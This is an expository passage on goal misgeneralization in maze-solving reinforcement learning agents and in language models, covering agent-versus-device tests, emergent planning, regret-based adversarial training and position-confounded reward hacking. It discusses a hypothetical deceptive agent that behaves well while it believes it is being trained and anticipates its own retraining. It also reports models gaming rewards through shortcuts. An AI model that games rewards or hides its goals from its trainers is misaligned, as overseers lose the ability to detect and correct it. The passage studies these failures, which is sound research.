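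Mazes make it hard to tell the two kinds of agent apart. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) define search as explicitly considering future steps before choosing the next one, and heuristics as shortcuts learned in training. They place the two on a continuum and warn that crude heuristics may be enough to solve a maze. They mention a network that seems to solve loop-free mazes by repeatedly removing dead ends (squares with only one remaining neighbor, other than the start and the goal) until only the route from start to goal is left.

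This procedure never tries out routes and compares them, but it does need to know which square is the goal. If a network like this had learned to treat the arrow's square as the goal, it would navigate new mazes well and finish at the arrow. That seems enough to show that Shah is right on the narrow question, unless discarding dead ends counts as search.

Langosco and colleagues do not claim to have demonstrated mesa-optimization, but they note that under a sufficiently broad definition, misaligned mesa-optimization might be equivalent to goal misgeneralization. A co-author later wrote in a forum discussion that it was a matter of definition, and that one could reasonably call an agent that reliably solves mazes an optimizer even if it does not search explicitly.

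The basic maze example therefore works without a mesa-optimizer. The deceptive arrow-seeker, however, seems to need something like planning, because it has to anticipate its own retraining.

### Agents and devices

If search is not required, some other test has to separate an agent with the wrong goal from one that is merely lost. Langosco and colleagues use a method that Laurent Orseau and colleagues had proposed in 2018. It asks whether a goal or a fixed rule better explains the path an agent took, which they call its trajectory, $\tau$. The two explanations have the probabilities

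$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first sum runs over possible goals $R$ and the second over "devices" $d$, which are fixed rules for reacting to what is immediately in view. The weight $\eta$ is the prior probability of each goal or device. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the test but, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

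The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid where every accessible square was equally likely in advance to be the goal. An agent with a given goal mostly moves towards it but sometimes moves at random. A device reacts only to whether the square in front of it is empty, a wall, the start or the goal. The researchers scripted four kinds of behavior. One, the misgeneralizing policy, takes the shortest path to the old goal after the goal has moved. Another, the capability failure, imitates an agent that has memorized one route. It starts somewhere unfamiliar, wanders at random for up to 50 steps, and follows the memorized route only if it crosses it.

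| Scripted behavior | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders, having memorized one route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better explanation. The gap for the misgeneralizing policy is 15.9, so if the logarithms are natural, having a goal makes its path about eight million times more probable than following a fixed rule does. For the wandering policy, the device explanation is better by about 3, which makes the path roughly twenty times more probable under that explanation. If both explanations start out equally likely, the wanderer has about a 5% chance of being an agent, which is close to the published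 6.7% given the rounding.

Both the misgeneralizing policy and the robust policy count as agents under the test, so the reward is still needed to tell them apart. The test also doesn't show whether a policy uses search, because a policy that had memorized the right move for every square on the grid would take the same paths to the old goal and count as an agent too.

The verdict also depends on which devices are allowed, and these are weak competitors because they cannot detect their position on the grid. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally hard to choose sensible prior probabilities for goals, that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and that the method does not naturally fit systems of several agents. They did not apply it to their trained mice. If applied to the five-by-five agent, it might well find a goal behind each run, but the goal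 would be the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others.

### Planning inside a puzzle-solver

By 2025, researchers had much better evidence of internal planning from agents that play a different puzzle, Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible. These agents use a recurrent network that runs several rounds of computation before each move. Nobody gave them a model of how the game works or a planning procedure.

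Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained simple classifiers to predict from the agent's activations where it would later walk and push boxes. The plans they decoded grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and changed when a route turned out to be blocked. They then edited the plans in levels with a short and a long route. Edits at the network's last layer made the agent walk the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random edits, and push a box along the long route in 80.6%, compared with 4.1%.

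In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the network's algorithm, which is the most relevant result for the maze example. Certain channels each represent a direction, and a high activation at a square means a box there will move in that direction. The network extends these paths square by square from both ends. Obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it, and if two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist.

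They also found a small mismatch between what the network learned and its reward. Training deducted 0.1 for every step, but the path channels do not record how long a path is. The network usually takes short paths because they connect to the target first, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. This preference resembles a harmless proxy for the base objective. It is less clear that the network represents an objective in the full sense that Hubinger and colleagues meant. Taufeeque and colleagues identify a learned value function in the path activations, but note that it differs from a typical one in several important ways.

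The result does not establish that the mouse plans. Its network has no recurrence and computes each move in a single pass. Bush and colleagues do report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a residual network, a design closer to the mouse's, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The Sokoban researchers also did not train an agent with a marker on every target and then move the markers. So far, the planner these experiments have produced has a nearly correct objective, and the mouse, which has the wrong goal, may not plan.

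Some newer systems search mazes in readable text. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) gave language models that accept images a picture of a maze and asked for the shortest path to a treasure. GPT-5.5 solved 96% of the mazes. The models typically wrote the maze out as a grid and worked through possible paths in text, sometimes for thousands of words. The instructions named the target, so a correct answer is little evidence of what goal a model would have learned from reward alone.

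## Colour against shape, cheese against dish: two visible cues that come apart

Langosco and colleagues ran a second maze experiment in which an agent chose between two objects, rather than between an object and a place as in the corner experiment. They trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, which they put on a random square of each maze so that no location could serve as a proxy. In the test mazes, they replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

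This closely resembles the red-door maze, with yellow in place of red and the line in place of the door. The agent went to the object with the familiar color and the wrong shape, much as a pseudo-aligned agent goes to red objects that are not doors. But Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization only if they assume the designer wanted lines, so the 89% measures a preference for color over shape rather than a failure rate.

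### Three color channels

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) reran the original code and found that objects often disappear when the game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, the line disappeared about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. If the two disappear independently, an agent with no preference, which goes to whatever it can see, would reach the gem about 65% of the time. The 89% is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though it probably still reflects some preference.

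The researchers built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends and clearly visible objects in pure colours. This cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. Most of the first 100 agents, which differed only in their random seed, again preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents went to the line. An agent looking only for yellow would have gone to the gem both times.

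The likely explanation is the way computers store color. An image reaches the agent as three grids of numbers, one for each color channel:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and all three work equally well in training. An agent that relies only on the green channel can't see a red line on a black background, so it goes to the gem. Likewise, an agent that relies only on the red channel can't see a green line.

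To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. Preferences split roughly evenly between the two, and many agents had no strong preference. The choice between these lines accounted for 56% of the variation among agents in the choice between the red line and the yellow gem.

Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore an arbitrary preference for one colour channel. Shape probably mattered too. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that relied on that channel and still preferred the line was presumably responding to its shape. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line, which shows up in only one channel, and expected no misgeneralization. For reasons that remain unexplained, about half of these agents pursued a yellow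 line in the test and half pursued a red gem.

The random seed also produced some unusual agents. Out of 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour. A researcher who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of seeing any particular behaviour that occurs in one agent out of 512.

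Brown and Young found the opposite preference, with shape influencing their agents' choices more than colour. They trained agents to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then tested them on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Brown and Young point to a known bias of convolutional networks towards shape, but the agents in the two earlier studies also had convolutional networks, so this bias can't be the whole reason. Brown and Young also used larger images, which may have made shapes easier to tell apart. They trained only one agent per training history, though the large number of histories partly makes up for this.

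These preferences were fairly consistent within each agent. Brown and Young scored every object using three quarters of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 90% of the remaining pairs. So an agent's choices among unfamiliar objects can be orderly even though training never rewarded it for choosing between them.

### Cheese on a dish

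The yellow line is one object with two features, whereas the arrow maze has two separate objects on one square. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* describes an experiment closer to the arrow maze. A mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, which is on a dish in most training mazes. The cheese corresponds to the exit and the dish to the arrow. In distinguishing mazes, the cheese and the dish are on different squares. Touching either one ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to the dish first can't reach the cheese.

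The researchers first trained agents in the ordinary way, on new mazes from a fixed mix. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes from 0 to 10%, with a mix of only distinguishing mazes for comparison, and tested the agents on mazes where the cheese and dish were apart. They also ran a version of the corner experiment, with the cheese usually in the top left corner. When distinguishing mazes were rare, the agents got little reward from the cheese in the test but often reached the dish or the corner, so they were pursuing the proxy, not lost.

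To avoid this failure, ordinary training needed about 1% of the mazes to be distinguishing with the dish and about 10% with the corner. The 2% that made such a difference in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. A corner that never moves may be an especially easy goal to learn because the mouse doesn't have to locate an object first, but the experiment does not test that explanation.

The 1% figure also depends on the mouse's input, a stack of grids with one each for the walls, the mouse and the cheese, but six identical ones for the dish. The researchers added the extra copies to encourage the mouse to learn to seek the dish. With only one dish grid, even ordinary training was somewhat robust with very few distinguishing mazes. Extra copies made ordinary training significantly more likely to fail.

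The experiment is poor evidence about how often agents would learn to seek a marker that had not been made prominent. It is better evidence for the idea that training favors proxies that stand out in the input, which CoinRun did not support. The researchers changed only the marker's prominence, and the agents learned a different goal.

More training helped a little. When 0.1% of the mazes were distinguishing mazes, ordinary training gradually stopped producing dish-seekers as it continued past the usual 200 million steps. With even fewer distinguishing mazes, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training still did not match what most of the paper's adversarial methods achieved in 200 million.

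### Why a few exceptions may not be enough

The paper's two theorems compare ordinary training with training against an adversary, a program that picks the mazes on which the agent does worst relative to what is possible. Let $V(\pi;\Lambda)$ be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that a policy $\pi$ earns on a mix of mazes $\Lambda$. Its regret is the shortfall from the best possible average:

$$G(\pi;\Lambda)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\Lambda)-V(\pi;\Lambda).$$

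Suppose that a fraction $\alpha$ of the training mazes and a larger fraction $\beta$ of the deployment mazes are distinguishing, meaning that in each one some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best reward by more than $C$. Suppose also that in all other mazes, every policy optimal for the proxy is optimal for the true goal. Real training never quite reaches the optimum, so suppose that it may stop at any policy within $\varepsilon$ of it.

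The first theorem says that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that pursues the proxy goal optimally in deployment and satisfies

$$G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}})\le\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})>\beta C.$$

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. Its loss is zero in the ordinary mazes and at most 1 in each distinguishing maze, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$, and training may therefore accept it.

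Suppose the cheese and the dish are apart in 1% of the training mazes, and a dish-seeker gets no cheese in those but always gets it in the rest. Ignoring the small discount for slow routes, it averages 0.99 out of a possible 1 in training. If the cheese and the dish are apart in every deployment maze, the same dish-seeker scores 0.

The second theorem concerns a policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of minimizing the largest regret that any mix of mazes could produce. This objective is called minimax expected regret. For such a policy,

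$$\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi;\Lambda)\le\min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad G(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}})\le\varepsilon.$$

An agent that can observe the whole maze could in principle act optimally in every maze, so the minimum on the left is 0. The policy's regret is then at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix, including the deployment mix. In the example, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese off the dish. The dish-seeker's regret would rise from 0.01 to 1, so it would no longer be an acceptable result of training. If the agent can't observe the whole maze, the guarantee may be weaker, because there may be no single policy that is best in all the mazes it can't tell apart.

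The first theorem shows that a misgeneralizing policy can pass training, but it does not predict that training will find one. It omits inductive biases by design. Something the theorem leaves out must explain the difference between 1% for the dish and 10% for the corner.

### Finding the mazes that matter

An adversary cannot search every possible maze, so the researchers tried two practical methods. The simpler one, robust prioritized level replay, trains the agent on mazes from a store of 4,096. It repeatedly draws new mazes from the training mix, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret. If the agent ignores the cheese, its regret is high in the rare mazes where the cheese is off the dish, so these mazes accumulate in the store and the agent trains on them far more often.

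The other method, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of the mazes it has used, such as by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square. A single useful maze can then produce many similar ones. In the main experiments, these edits never separated the cheese from the dish, so ACCEL could copy a distinguishing maze only after it had sampled one from the training mix. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese freely, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even with no distinguishing mazes in the mix.

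The adversary selects mazes for high regret because selecting for low reward favours unsolvable ones. In the corner environment, for most training mixes, adversaries that selected for low reward filled around 80% of their store with mazes where the mouse couldn't reach the cheese. No policy can score above 0 in such a maze, so the agent learns nothing from it. The maze's regret is also 0, so a regret-based adversary discards it.

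To calculate regret, the adversary needs to know the best possible reward. The researchers tried calculating this exactly, by solving each maze with a shortest-path algorithm, and estimating it as the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that maze. The weakness of the estimate is that if a dish-seeker has never reached the cheese in a maze, its estimated best reward is 0, and so is its estimated regret.

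In the corner version, every adversarial method generalized correctly when 1% of mazes were distinguishing, a share at which ordinary training failed. ACCEL with exact regret was very robust in all the environments at every positive share tested, down to one maze in 100,000. Each of the other combinations failed below some share, and the simpler method with estimated regret was generally the weakest. Some agents also had blind spots, particular squares where they still failed to get the cheese.

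All of this assumes that training can include mazes that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, and that the reward is correct in those mazes. The designer doesn't have to know the proxy in advance. For the arrow maze, the generator must be able to sometimes place the arrow away from the exit, and the agent must still be rewarded only for reaching the exit. The first condition is easy to meet in a simulator. The second may be harder to meet outside one, because designers often haven't thought about unusual cases when they write a reward.

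This method would probably also fail against the deceptive arrow-seeker, because that agent has no regret in any maze it believes is part of training. The second theorem does not cover the agent unless the adversary can also produce situations that the agent believes are deployment.

### Keys and chests

In the next case, the proxy is a means to the goal. Matthew Barnett proposed the environment in September 2019, and Langosco and colleagues built it. A mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys limited the reward. The test mazes reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless, but the mouse still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

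Langosco and colleagues call this an instrumental goal, because keys are useful only for opening chests. They suggest that the mouse may have learned to value keys because it comes across them more often than it earns a reward. In Hubinger and colleagues' scheme, the goal is closer to side-effect alignment, since pursuing the proxy brings about the rewarded outcome.

The 2025 version used three keys and ten chests in most training mazes, and ten keys and three chests in the distinguishing ones. Ordinary training again needed about 10% distinguishing mazes. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training because an agent rarely earns a high reward by chance when there are only three chests, so the estimate of the best possible reward was too low in the distinguishing mazes. ACCEL worked with exact regret. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) introduced an estimate that better identifies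 difficult levels, especially in large environments, in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. It may help here, but they aimed to improve performance in general.

Keys can distract language models too. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent in a grid world always fetched a key, unlocked a door and reached its goal. When the researchers removed the door, the useless key still influenced the agent's behavior. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. This is a looser parallel than it first appears, because nobody had trained the model on that grid world with a misleading reward.

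### The same design with language models

Two studies from 2026 trained language models with a cue that always accompanied the right answer or action, then separated the cue from that answer or action. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 math problems, which usually call for running code. They added a meaningless tag to every factual question, such as one that imitated an entry in a web index. The reward depended only on the final answer.

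When the researchers put this tag on school math problems, the model searched the web in 40.1% of cases, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the tag, 84.4% without) because it could ignore the search results and still solve the problem. An adversary looking for regret would hardly detect this habit. They removed it by having another language model judge each tool call and deducting reward for unnecessary ones. This method requires someone to specify the unwanted behavior.

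Yang and colleagues also varied how reliably a cue went with searching, using an instruction about the format of the answer as the cue. On the harder math problems, the cue raised the search rate by 21.7 percentage points when the correlation in training was perfect, by 11.7 points at 80%, and not at all at 70%. The cue still had an effect when a fifth of its appearances in training contradicted it, whereas 10% distinguishing mazes were enough to correct the mouse. The comparison is rough, because they trained for only 30 steps with one random seed per condition.

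Cues associated with code had little effect when Yang and colleagues attached them to the math problems. The model had hardly improved at math during training, and they conclude that a cue affects the model's behaviour only when the model has learned to use the tool well.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on multiple-choice math problems where the correct answer was always option A. Every reward was correct. With the options shuffled, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 chose A 94% of the time and got 31% of the answers right. After training on shuffled options, the same model got 82% right. Some models, including the larger Qwen2.5 models, resisted the shortcut of choosing A.

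The models' written reasoning often showed that they could still solve the problems. A judge model found that in 66% of cases, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's reasoning supported the correct answer but the model chose a wrong option. A stricter check of the final number in the reasoning gave a figure of 19%. In retaining this ability, the models resemble the CoinRun agent. However, "choose A" is a fixed rule that requires no skill, so a model following it can be described as a device at least as well as an agent with a goal.

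The habit also spread to other subjects. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A on 77% of general knowledge questions, compared with 27% after training on shuffled options. On a single prompt with a harmful option and an honest one, it chose the harmful option 84% of the time when that option was listed as A and never when it was listed as B. Another 200 training steps on shuffled problems restored some models, but two of the three 1.5-billion-parameter models still chose A on about 84% of the general knowledge questions.

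Earlier training can also affect which of two readings a model adopts. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents trained on one object and then another still valued features of the first object, even when the second did not share them. Anthropic reported a similar result for language models in 2026. Its researchers trained one model on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and another on documents that attributed the same preferences to pro-American values. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on identical examples of those preferences, and the models generalized towards different values.
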